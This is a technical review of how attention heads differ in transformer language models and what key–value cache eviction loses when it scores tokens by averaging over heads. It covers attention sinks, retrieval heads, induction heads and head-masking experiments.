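# Differences between attention heads, and what is lost when a compressed cache scores tokens by averaging over heads

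## Attention heads, the key–value cache and eviction

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains multiple attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Even within a layer, heads do different work. A few retrieve specific facts from far back in the text, while many draw mainly on the first tokens and the most recent ones. As the model writes, it stores data about every past token for the heads of every layer. This store is called the key–value (KV) cache, and with a long text it can take up more memory than the model itself. Engineers shrink it by deleting the parts that seem least useful, which requires a rule for scoring each token's usefulness. Because heads can differ greatly in how much they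 need a given token, it matters whether the rule scores tokens separately for each head or merges the heads' scores into one.

### What a head computes

Vaswani and colleagues set out the standard form of attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To process token *t*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *t*, and divides each result by the square root of *d*, the length of these vectors. The softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

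$$\alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}=\frac{\exp\big(q^{(h)}_t\cdot k^{(h)}_j/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp\big(q^{(h)}_t\cdot k^{(h)}_i/\sqrt d\big)},\qquad o^{(h)}_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}\,v^{(h)}_j$$

The weight α is the attention mass that head *h* places on token *j*. If the scaled dot products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the masses are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Descriptions of the transformer usually have the layer join its heads' outputs end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, write the same operation in a more revealing way. If one cuts the matrix into a block for each head, the layer's output is exactly a sum of separate contributions:

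$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{h} W^{(h)}_O\,o^{(h)}_t$$

Each head has its own softmax, which distributes a total attention mass of one over the tokens. A token can therefore hold 0.9 of the mass in one head and 0.001 in another, and the first head will pass on that token's value almost undiluted regardless of the second. The layer adds up the heads' outputs but never averages their masses, so a token's average mass over heads plays no part in the model's computation.

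### The cache and its cost

A model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and computing attention for each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values never change, and the model computes them once and stores them.

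How much the key–value cache must store depends on how many sets of keys and values each layer has. In the original design, multi-head attention, every query head has its own set. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all the query heads of a layer share one set, to reduce the amount of data that the hardware must move at each decoding step. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced grouped-query attention (GQA), which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one shared set. They found quality close to that of multi-head attention at nearly the speed of multi-query attention. Most open models now use GQA. Below, a KV head is one stored set of keys and values, and an entry is the key and value of one token in one KV head.

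Llama-3.1-8B, a model that many of the experiments use, has 32 layers with 32 query heads each, but only 8 KV heads per layer, so four query heads share each one. Keys and values have 128 components, and each component takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. One token then costs

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 KV heads × 128 components × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB. For a context of 1,048,576 tokens, the usual binary "million", that makes 137 GB, which is the figure Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, give for the earlier Llama-3-8B. Their point of comparison is a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Without grouping, the same model would need four times as much, about 550 GB.

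The cache stores 256 entries of 512 bytes each for every token, one per KV head in each layer. A compression method doesn't have to keep or delete all 256 together.

### What deletion does to a head

Eviction permanently removes entries from the cache. Other methods store every entry at lower precision, or keep everything and read only part of it at each step. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* that when an entry is evicted, its term disappears from the softmax denominator and its attention weight is redistributed among the remaining tokens. In the example above, evicting the first token raises the weights of the other two from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. The weights still sum to 1, so eviction changes the head's output without scaling it down.

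Go and Park derive a formula for how much evicting an entry changes a head's output. Rearranged, it gives the change as α(*o*′ − *v*), where α is the mass the head places on the evicted entry, *v* is the entry's value, and *o*′ is the head's output without it. So the loss is large when the head places much mass on the entry and the rest of the cache contains nothing similar. Often the cache does contain something similar, since later tokens absorb information from earlier ones as they pass through the layers. But Gu and colleagues note that an isolated fact, such as a password, may survive only in its original entries.

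### Attention sinks

The simplest way to bound the cache is to keep the latest tokens and drop the rest, but this fails badly. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) traced the failure to the loss of the first few tokens. They ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with a 1,024-token cache and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020.

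The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60. Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect to the softmax, whose weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant to the current query. The surplus weight goes to the opening tokens, called attention sinks, because every later token can attend to them during training. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers saw heavy attention to the first token in every head above the two lowest layers, though they averaged over sentences only 16 tokens long. If a sink holds 0.8 of a head's attention weight and the cache loses it, every other token's weight grows fivefold, and the head's output no longer resembles anything the later layers received in training.

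StreamingLLM, the method they built on this finding, keeps a few sinks (four are usually enough) and a sliding window of recent tokens. It applies the same rule in every head and computes no scores. Memory use stays constant and the model can run over millions of tokens, but it discards everything between the sinks and the window. In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this loss with questions about ten documents, only one of which held the answer. They moved that document to different positions, and StreamingLLM did poorly whenever it fell outside the kept tokens.

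### Two ways to score a token

A method that keeps entries from the middle of a text needs a retention score, a number by which it ranks the entries of a head. The two standard baseline scores both come from attention mass that the model has already produced.

In H2O (Heavy-Hitter Oracle), a method by Zhang and colleagues, each head keeps a running total of the attention mass each token has received from all queries so far. After prefill, the head retains the tokens with the highest totals, the "heavy hitters", along with an equal number of the most recent tokens. At each decoding step, the head adds the new query's masses to the totals, and the newest token replaces the oldest in the recent set. The head then evicts one token with a low total from outside that set. With a fifth of the cache, the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B scored 78.45 on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning,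 compared with 78.51 with the full cache. It scored 55.82 when that fifth held only recent tokens.

A running total of attention weights favours older tokens because more queries have been able to attend to them. Zhang and colleagues tried dividing the total by the number of queries, but the results got worse. *KV-Compress* (Rehg, 2024) raises a practical objection: computing the total requires the full matrix of attention weights, and fast attention software gains much of its speed by never writing that matrix to memory.

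*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both difficulties by scoring tokens using only the queries in an observation window, which consists of the last tokens of the prompt, typically 32. For each head, it adds up the attention that these queries place on every earlier token. It then replaces each token's total with the highest total among that token and its near neighbours. Without this step, a model may retrieve the country code of a phone number but hallucinate the remaining digits. Each head keeps its top-scoring tokens and the whole window, and evicts the rest of the prompt. On Mistral-7B, SnapKV with 1,024 prompt tokens per head outperformed H2O with 4,096 on 11 of 16 datasets.

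Rehg puts the two scores into one notation, which shows where the heads stay apart:

$$M^{\text{H2O}}_{h,j}=\sum_{i}\alpha^{(h)}_{i,j},\qquad M^{\text{SnapKV}}_{h,j}=\max_{|m-j|\le r}\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{window}}\alpha^{(h)}_{i,m}$$

Here *i* runs over queries, and *r* is the reach of the smoothing, three tokens to either side in the common setting. Both formulas sum over queries but not over heads, so the index *h* remains on the left and each head has its own ranking. Li and colleagues describe their procedure as voting "across all heads", which can mislead, because their code sums only over queries and then picks the top tokens for each head. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that a token can be kept in one head and evicted from another, and they contrast this with SpAtten, an earlier system that accumulates attention over heads and layers.

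In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share each cached key and value. With four query heads in a group, each entry gets four scores, but its memory is freed only if it is evicted for all four heads, so the scores must be combined. Rehg sums the scores within the group, while Feng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Ada-KV*, take their mean, which gives the same ranking because the two differ by a constant factor. SnapKV's original code avoided combining scores by copying each shared key and value once per query head before compressing. Three quarters of the cache was therefore duplicates, and the method had to shrink it more than fourfold before it used less memory than an ordinary GQA cache.

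### How many entries, and which

Every eviction method determines how many entries each KV head may keep, called its head budget, and which entries fill that budget. If Llama-3.1-8B may keep an average of 1,024 entries per KV head, a layer has 8,192 entries to divide among its eight KV heads. The method can divide them equally, or it can give several thousand to a retrieval head, which finds and passes on specific information from anywhere in the context, and a few hundred to each of the others.

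H2O and SnapKV both keep the same number of cache entries for every head in a layer, partly for engineering reasons. Equal lengths let the software store a layer's cache as one rectangular block. Rehg points out that in standard inference systems, trimming one head more than the others leaves gaps in the block and frees no memory. Rehg's own system avoids this by storing each head's entries in separate small pages.

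Feng and colleagues justify ranking entries by mass. They prove that, once the head budgets are fixed, keeping the entries with the most mass in each head minimises an upper bound on the change in the layer's output. The guarantee holds for the query that supplied the masses, but the retained entries have to serve later queries. A retention score is therefore a forecast of which entries are decode-relevant, meaning that at least one head will read them strongly while the model writes its answer. Merging scores over heads can make the forecast miss an entry that only one head will read strongly.

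### How researchers test compression

Most of the evidence comes from three tests. In needle-in-a-haystack, the experimenter hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model to retrieve it, varying the document's length and the sentence's position. Li and colleagues ran this test on documents of up to 380,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 tokens. They reported correct retrieval up to 140,000 tokens and only a small drop beyond that.

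RULER is a set of 13 synthetic tasks, most of them harder versions of the needle test: several needles of which the model must return one, several values under one key, or several questions at once. In other tasks, the model must trace chains of variable assignments, list the most frequent words, or answer questions from passages padded with distracting text. LongBench is closer to ordinary use. The experiments here use 16 of its datasets, covering questions about one or several documents, summaries, learning from examples, synthetic tasks and code completion. Llama-3.1-8B averages only 49.20 out of 100 on LongBench even with its full cache, so a compressed cache should be judged by its distance from the full-cache score. Recent methods do well by that measure. Gu and colleagues, who train a small network to produce the retention scores, remove 75% of Qwen3-8B's cache and lose 1.36 points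 on LongBench and 3.72 on RULER. Needle tasks are better than summaries for detecting damage to single entries, because losing one sentence can make a needle question unanswerable but have little effect on a summary.

Whether the model sees the question before or after eviction matters as much as the choice of benchmark. In question-aware compression, the question is already in the prompt when eviction takes place. This suits SnapKV because its observation window then contains the question, and the window's queries already attend to tokens relevant to the answer. In question-agnostic compression, the model compresses the document before receiving the question, as when a service stores a document for many users or a conversation takes a new turn. Li and colleagues themselves found that different instructions about the same document make different positions important.

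Feng and colleagues tested SnapKV on Llama-3.1-8B with and without the question in view. With an average of 1,024 cache entries per head, it scored 47.84 on LongBench with the question and 37.56 without it. On RULER at 16,000 tokens, without the question, it scored 87.59 when it kept 80% of the cache and 44.02 when it kept 20%. Even with 80% of the cache, it scored only 62.4 on one of the single-needle tests.

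## Early evidence that heads have different roles

Merging scores over heads loses information only to the extent that the heads attend to different tokens. Much of the early evidence of such differences dates from 2019 and comes from models much smaller than today's, tested on short inputs.

### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. BERT reads a whole passage at once, in both directions, and produces a vector for each token instead of generating text. The researchers ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia extracts of at most 128 tokens and measured how each head distributed its attention. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention widely,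 typically giving no single word more than a tenth of it.

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. This token usually occurs twice in an input, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64. The behavior of one head in layer 8 suggests why it receives so much. For the direct object of a verb, this head attends to the verb, but for words that are not nouns it attends mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues concluded that heads attend to the separator to do nothing. They also found supporting evidence that, from layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affect BERT's output. The separator therefore resembles the attention sinks that researchers later found in models that write text.

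The test for grammar took the word a head attends to most as its prediction of a related word, and compared these predictions with hand-made annotations of newspaper text. The baseline always predicts the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
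| Possessive to its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The first four rows belong to four different heads, and no head did well at grammar in general. Another head was fairly good at coreference, linking a mention such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a system of four hand-written rules.

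The heads for determiners and for direct objects are both in layer 8, so heads in the same layer can have quite different roles. Yet when Clark and colleagues compared the attention of every pair of heads, they found that heads in the same layer often attended similarly. Both findings matter for cache compression, because merging scores does little harm among heads that attend alike.

### Pruning with learned gates

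Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They criticized earlier analyses for averaging attention weights over all heads or keeping only the maximum, which obscures what individual heads do and how much each one matters. Their models have an encoder, which has 48 heads and reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the Russian, German or French translation. For each predicted word, the researchers traced the word's score back through the network to estimate how much each head had contributed. In every layer, a few heads contributed far more than the others.

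Most of these heads had a recognisable role. Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed a grammatical relation clearly better than a fixed-distance guess. One pointed correctly from verb to object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the guess. Every model also had one head in its first layer that pointed to rare words. In the model trained on subtitles, that head pointed to the rarest token in the sentence 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens.

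To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate *g* between 0 and 1, which has the same value for every sentence. Ideally, training would charge a fixed price for each gate above zero. But the number of open gates changes in whole steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They therefore made each gate a random variable, drawn afresh for every training batch, with some probability of being exactly 0 and some of being exactly 1. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly, so the sum of these probabilities can replace the count:

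$$\text{output}=\sum_h g_h\,W_O^{(h)}o^{(h)},\qquad L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. The researchers started with a fully trained model and kept training the encoder with the gates in place. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for lost encoder heads. Almost every gate ended up either open or closed with near certainty, so one can delete the heads whose gates are closed.

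On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU score by 0.15 points from about 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On subtitles, a model with four encoder heads stayed within 0.25 points of the full model. A model with 17 heads left still had all the identified roles. With fewer, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. The result therefore shows how few heads are enough after training has redistributed the roles, and the original model may have been using more.

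### Masking heads without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the outputs of chosen heads to zero without changing the trained weights. They used an English–French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first masked one head at a time. Of the translation model's 96 encoder heads, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when masked, and masking 4 of those improved the translations. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU, from 36.05. The effects of masking a head on two different test sets had a correlation above 0.5, so the ranking of heads was partly independent of the data.

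Next they reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This did little harm in most layers, and none of the losses in BERT was significant. The exception was the last layer in which the translation model's decoder attends to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

Finally, they removed heads from the whole model in steps of 10%, starting with those whose masking would affect the prediction error least, as estimated from the error's gradient. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% with no noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when more were removed.

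### Why most heads can go and a few cannot

Removing heads one at a time made no measurable difference for 88 of the 96 encoder heads, yet the model broke down long before it had lost that share of its heads. One likely reason is duplication. Suppose two heads both pass on the subject of a sentence, and later layers need it from only one of them. Masking both would destroy the function, but a test that masks one head at a time would make each look useless. The same test would reveal the importance of a head with no duplicate. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, observed partial substitution of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. When they masked the heads that were copying an answer from the text, other heads began to copy it, but accuracy still collapsed.

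Heads can also be idle on most inputs, like the BERT head that attends to the separator token unless the current word is an object. Averaging over a test set makes such a head look unimportant even if it is essential in a few sentences. Other heads may be surplus. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which *H* heads have to pick out *F* hidden features, and reports that about *H* − *F* heads can be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. In this model, the surplus heads put their attention on irrelevant tokens.

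Evicting most of a head's cache entries may be unsafe even if the whole head can be removed safely. A masked head adds nothing to the layer's output, but a head that has lost entries still adds a vector of ordinary size, which may be wrong.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned to models that predict each token from the ones before it, as today's language models do. One of their examples is the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which "sat" is a likely continuation. Two heads in different layers can find it:

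1. At the first "sat", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds information about "cat" to the vector of "sat".
2. A head in a later layer computes its key for "sat" from that vector, so the key now carries the information that "cat" came before.
3. At the second "cat", the later head's query matches this key. The head attends to "sat" and raises the probability that the model will write it next.

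The later head is called an induction head. Since the procedure works for any tokens, Olsson and colleagues identify such heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that following token more likely. The cache entry for "sat" is of little use to the head until "cat" appears again, so the attention the head gave that entry earlier is a poor guide to whether the entry will be needed later.

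The mechanism requires two layers, so one-layer models never develop it. In deeper models, induction heads appear abruptly, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models suddenly get much better at using context, which the researchers measured by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, making the first head unnecessary, one-layer models improved in the same way. In small models without feed-forward layers, masking the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of context. The researchers had no masking results for their largest models and describe the evidence there as correlational.

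Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the idea on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used few-shot prompts, which gave ten examples of a task, such as matching countries to their capitals, followed by a new case. Besides induction heads, they studied function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To score a head for this role, they recorded its average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, inserted the recorded output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

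The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the rest. Still, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so masking the top induction heads could also remove function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt masked induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. With this separation, in models above a billion parameters, masking induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as masking random heads, while masking function-vector heads still reduced it sharply.

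Induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the gain between the 50th and the 500th token, though the gap shrank with model size. The two papers use "in-context learning" for different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Induction scores therefore predict a head's importance for some tasks but not others, which is a risk for methods that use them to decide which heads get a large cache.

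Heads also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

### Whether attention shows what a head does

Much of this evidence names a head's role after the tokens it attends to. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already questioned such readings, reporting that attention weights often do not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each input matters, and that very different weights can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one means by the word.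 They tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one after another, and found that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic, so their existence did not show attention to be uninformative. Clark and colleagues answered the objection differently. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, whether or not it used that knowledge in a given prediction.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) show in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output does not determine its weights if the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have independent components. Suppose the values of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. With 128 components per value, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a few paragraphs of text contain enough tokens for this to happen. *More Identifiable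 yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the analysis ignores how a head computes its weights from queries and keys, whose number of components also limits which weights are possible.

In the example, the first set of weights gives the middle token 0.8 of the attention mass, but evicting that token raises the other two weights to 0.5 each and leaves the output at 2. A large weight therefore doesn't prove that evicting the token would change the head's output.

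A head can have a distinctive attention pattern without being especially important to the model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes two attention profiles, one focused on repetition and one on novelty, among the heads of Llama-3.1-70B that best match human brain signals. Similar profiles recur in other models. Yet removing the heads that best fit the novelty profile usually did less damage than removing random heads, and never did over 0.3 points more.

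To show that a model relies on a head, researchers have to change the head and measure what happens. The early studies differ in how far they did so:

| Study | Models | What the researchers did to heads | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | Observed them only | None |
| Voita and colleagues | Translation models | Removed them with learned gates | Yes |
| Michel and colleagues | Translation model, BERT | Masked them singly and in bulk | None |
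| Olsson and colleagues | 34 transformers | Masked them in small models, observed them in large ones | None |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 language models | Replaced their outputs with averages | None |

### Matching heads across models

If the same heads appeared in every model, researchers could find the important ones once and reuse the list. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested this in the most favourable case, where only the random starting weights differ. They trained copies of 26 small model designs, the largest with 124 million parameters. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention weights. In a model with eight layers, the best matches had an average similarity of about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, where 1 means identical. These figures may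 overstate the similarity between copies, since several heads can be matched to the same one. The prompts were also short, and similarity fell as they grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights small, made heads more alike across copies with almost no loss in performance. The running vector to which every layer adds its output was more stable than the heads, which helps explain how the copies can behave alike while dividing the work differently among their heads.

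Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared attention in 67 models of 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, weighting it by the size of the vector that each head adds to the layer's output. When they averaged this weighted attention over heads and ranked the tokens of a document by it, each model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others. The models differed more in how they distribute this attention among their heads. Heads in different models have no natural counterparts, so the study could compare only ten bands of depth, and the correlation between models with different architectures was just 0.37. Within one model, the distribution hardly changed from one set of documents to another, with a correlation of 0.99. An average over heads thus captures a property of the text that most models share,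 while the division of attention among heads is specific to each model.

The same kinds of head tend to appear in different models, but their locations vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classifies 1,088 heads from several models and finds the standard induction pattern in 100 of them, while between 35% and 63% attend mainly to the first token. A new model therefore probably contains induction heads and many sink-dominated heads, but identifying them requires tests on that model.

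## Retrieval heads and their causal role in recall

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) suspected that when a model answers a needle question correctly, a few heads copy the needle into the answer. They named these retrieval heads, devised a score to find them, and then switched them off to see whether recall failed.

### The copy score

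In their running example, the needle is a sentence about the best activity in San Francisco. It ends with "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The researchers ask the model what to do in San Francisco and record every head's attention as it writes its answer. A head copies a token if two conditions hold at the same step:

1. Of all the tokens in the context, the one that receives most of the head's attention lies in the needle.
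2. That token is the same as the one the model is writing.

The head's score for the run is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies. With *k* for the set of needle tokens and *g* for the set of tokens that head *h* copies,

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A simplified example uses only the ten words quoted above and counts each as one token. When the model writes "sandwich", "eat", "Dolores" or "Park", a head's attention peaks on that word in the needle. At the other six steps, it peaks on the first token of the text. The head has copied four of the ten tokens, so its score is 0.4.

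The score considers only the token that receives the most attention, regardless of how much it receives. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention mass on a sink and 0.35 on "sandwich" gets no credit for that step, although evicting the entry for "sandwich" would clearly change its output. The score also does not identify a mechanism. An ordinary induction head would earn credit too, because it would attend to "Park" in the needle once the model has written "Dolores".

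For each model, Wu and colleagues prepared three needles, each with its own question and surrounding text. They used 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and put each needle at 10 depths per length, which makes 600 runs per model. They checked by hand that the model could not answer from memory. A head whose average score exceeded 0.1 counted as a retrieval head.

An average score of 0.1 can mean that a head copies a tenth of the needle in every run, or the whole needle in one run out of ten. To distinguish these cases, the researchers also measured activation frequency, the share of runs in which a head copies at least one token.

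### Few heads, mostly in place before long-context training

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested models from four families (Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), most of them with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Between 45% and 73% of the heads scored zero, and only 3% to 6% passed the threshold. In the published version of the paper (2025), they add that just 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5. A model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-2-7B, would therefore have about 30 to 60 retrieval heads, and between one and eight of them would copy more than half of the needle.

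In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on long texts, 12 heads copied something in every run, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 did. The other retrieval heads were active only in some contexts or on some phrases, such as the one naming the park. Lin and colleagues later found that the set of active heads changes even from token to token.

Further training left the pattern of scores largely intact. The scores of Llama-2-7B and its long-context version correlated at 0.84, those of Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version at 0.87, and those of Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model derived from it, at 0.91. No correlation between families exceeded 0.05. But a head in one model has no natural counterpart in an unrelated model, so two families could retrieve in the same way and still show no correlation.

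Wu and colleagues concluded that retrieval heads arise in ordinary pretraining and that long-context training merely uses them. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, could check this on models they trained from scratch, first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 262,144. They applied the same threshold of 0.1 at both stages and counted only heads that can attend to the whole text. Their 600-million-parameter models came in three designs, each trained three times. In two designs, every retrieval head found after the first stage remained one after the second. In the third, an average of 8.00 out of 8.33 did. The design with the narrowest heads also went from an average of 4 retrieval heads to 7, so long-context training can add retrieval heads as well as reuse existing ones.

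The length of the test texts affects which heads a detector finds. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) finds that the heads detected at 8,000 and at 128,000 tokens in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B only partly overlap. But the heads found at one length were also needed at the other. Masking those found at 8,000 tokens cut text retrieval to 9.1% on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, and masking those found at 128,000 tokens cut it to zero on inputs of 8,000 to 35,000.

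### What happens when retrieval heads are masked

To test whether models depend on their retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring ones, ran a new set of needle tests, and compared the results with masking the same number of random heads. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with its top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model they tested this way scored below 50.

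The next experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and tasks closer to ordinary use. For extractive question answering, GPT-4 wrote questions about single paragraphs from recent news articles, which Mistral could not have memorised. The other two tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. On these two, Mistral either answered at once or first wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought).

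| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

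The news questions give the cleanest result. Masking 100 random heads cost almost nothing, while masking 100 retrieval heads cost over 23 points.

From the reasoning tasks, Wu and colleagues concluded that written reasoning relies on retrieval heads because each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps, whereas direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the model's weights. One of their examples is a problem about buying three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model changed the price of the trousers from $22.50 to $22 and left the shoes out of the total.

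The figures support this conclusion only in part. When the model answers GSM8K questions directly, it scores just 2.5% before any masking, so the score could hardly fall. When the model reasons in writing, masking 100 random heads lowers its MMLU score by 14.3 points, compared with 18.8 for the retrieval heads, so most of that loss is not specific to retrieval. The difference is much larger on GSM8K, where masking random heads lowers the score by 2.0 points and masking retrieval heads lowers it by 21.3.

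*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence from Qwen and Gemma models that reason in writing while counting items in a long text. The experimenters selected heads on one set of inputs and masked them on another. Masking the selected heads impaired the model's ability to name the next item more than masking the same number of heads from the same layers did.

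### Three ways in which recall fails

Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three kinds. In incomplete retrieval, the model reports only part of the needle, for instance recommending Dolores Park on a sunny day without mentioning the sandwich. In wrong extraction, which also happened without masking, the retrieval heads are active but attend to an irrelevant sentence, which the model then reports. In hallucination, the model invents an answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its retrieval heads attend mostly to the first tokens of the text, the attention sink.

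The kind of error changed as the researchers masked more heads. Incomplete answers typically began once they were masking heads with scores above 0.4. The weaker heads still copied some phrases, so the answers included part of the needle. Hallucinations became more common as they masked more heads.

The third kind of error is the most troublesome for anyone who relies on the answers, because the model gives no sign that anything is missing. With its retrieval heads masked, Llama-2-7B-80K recommended going to the beach in a fluent sentence. Heavier masking does reduce fluency. In the published examples with 100 heads masked, a request to paraphrase a sentence about a forest with murmuring trees produced a line about "murmurous shapes" that "say colossal tales".

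A compressed cache could plausibly cause the same failure. If eviction removes the needle's entries from a retrieval head's cache, much of the attention they would have received may go to the attention sink, which nearly every compression method keeps.

### How far the masking evidence reaches

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) repeated the needle experiment on somewhat newer models than those in the original study, which date from 2023 and early 2024. The needle was a random five-character passphrase in up to 4,096 tokens of text. Bayram detected retrieval heads with a simplified copy score, which measures how often a head's attention peaks anywhere in the needle as the answer begins. Masking the 87 detected heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it from 100% to 58%. Masking the same number of random heads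 had no effect in either model.

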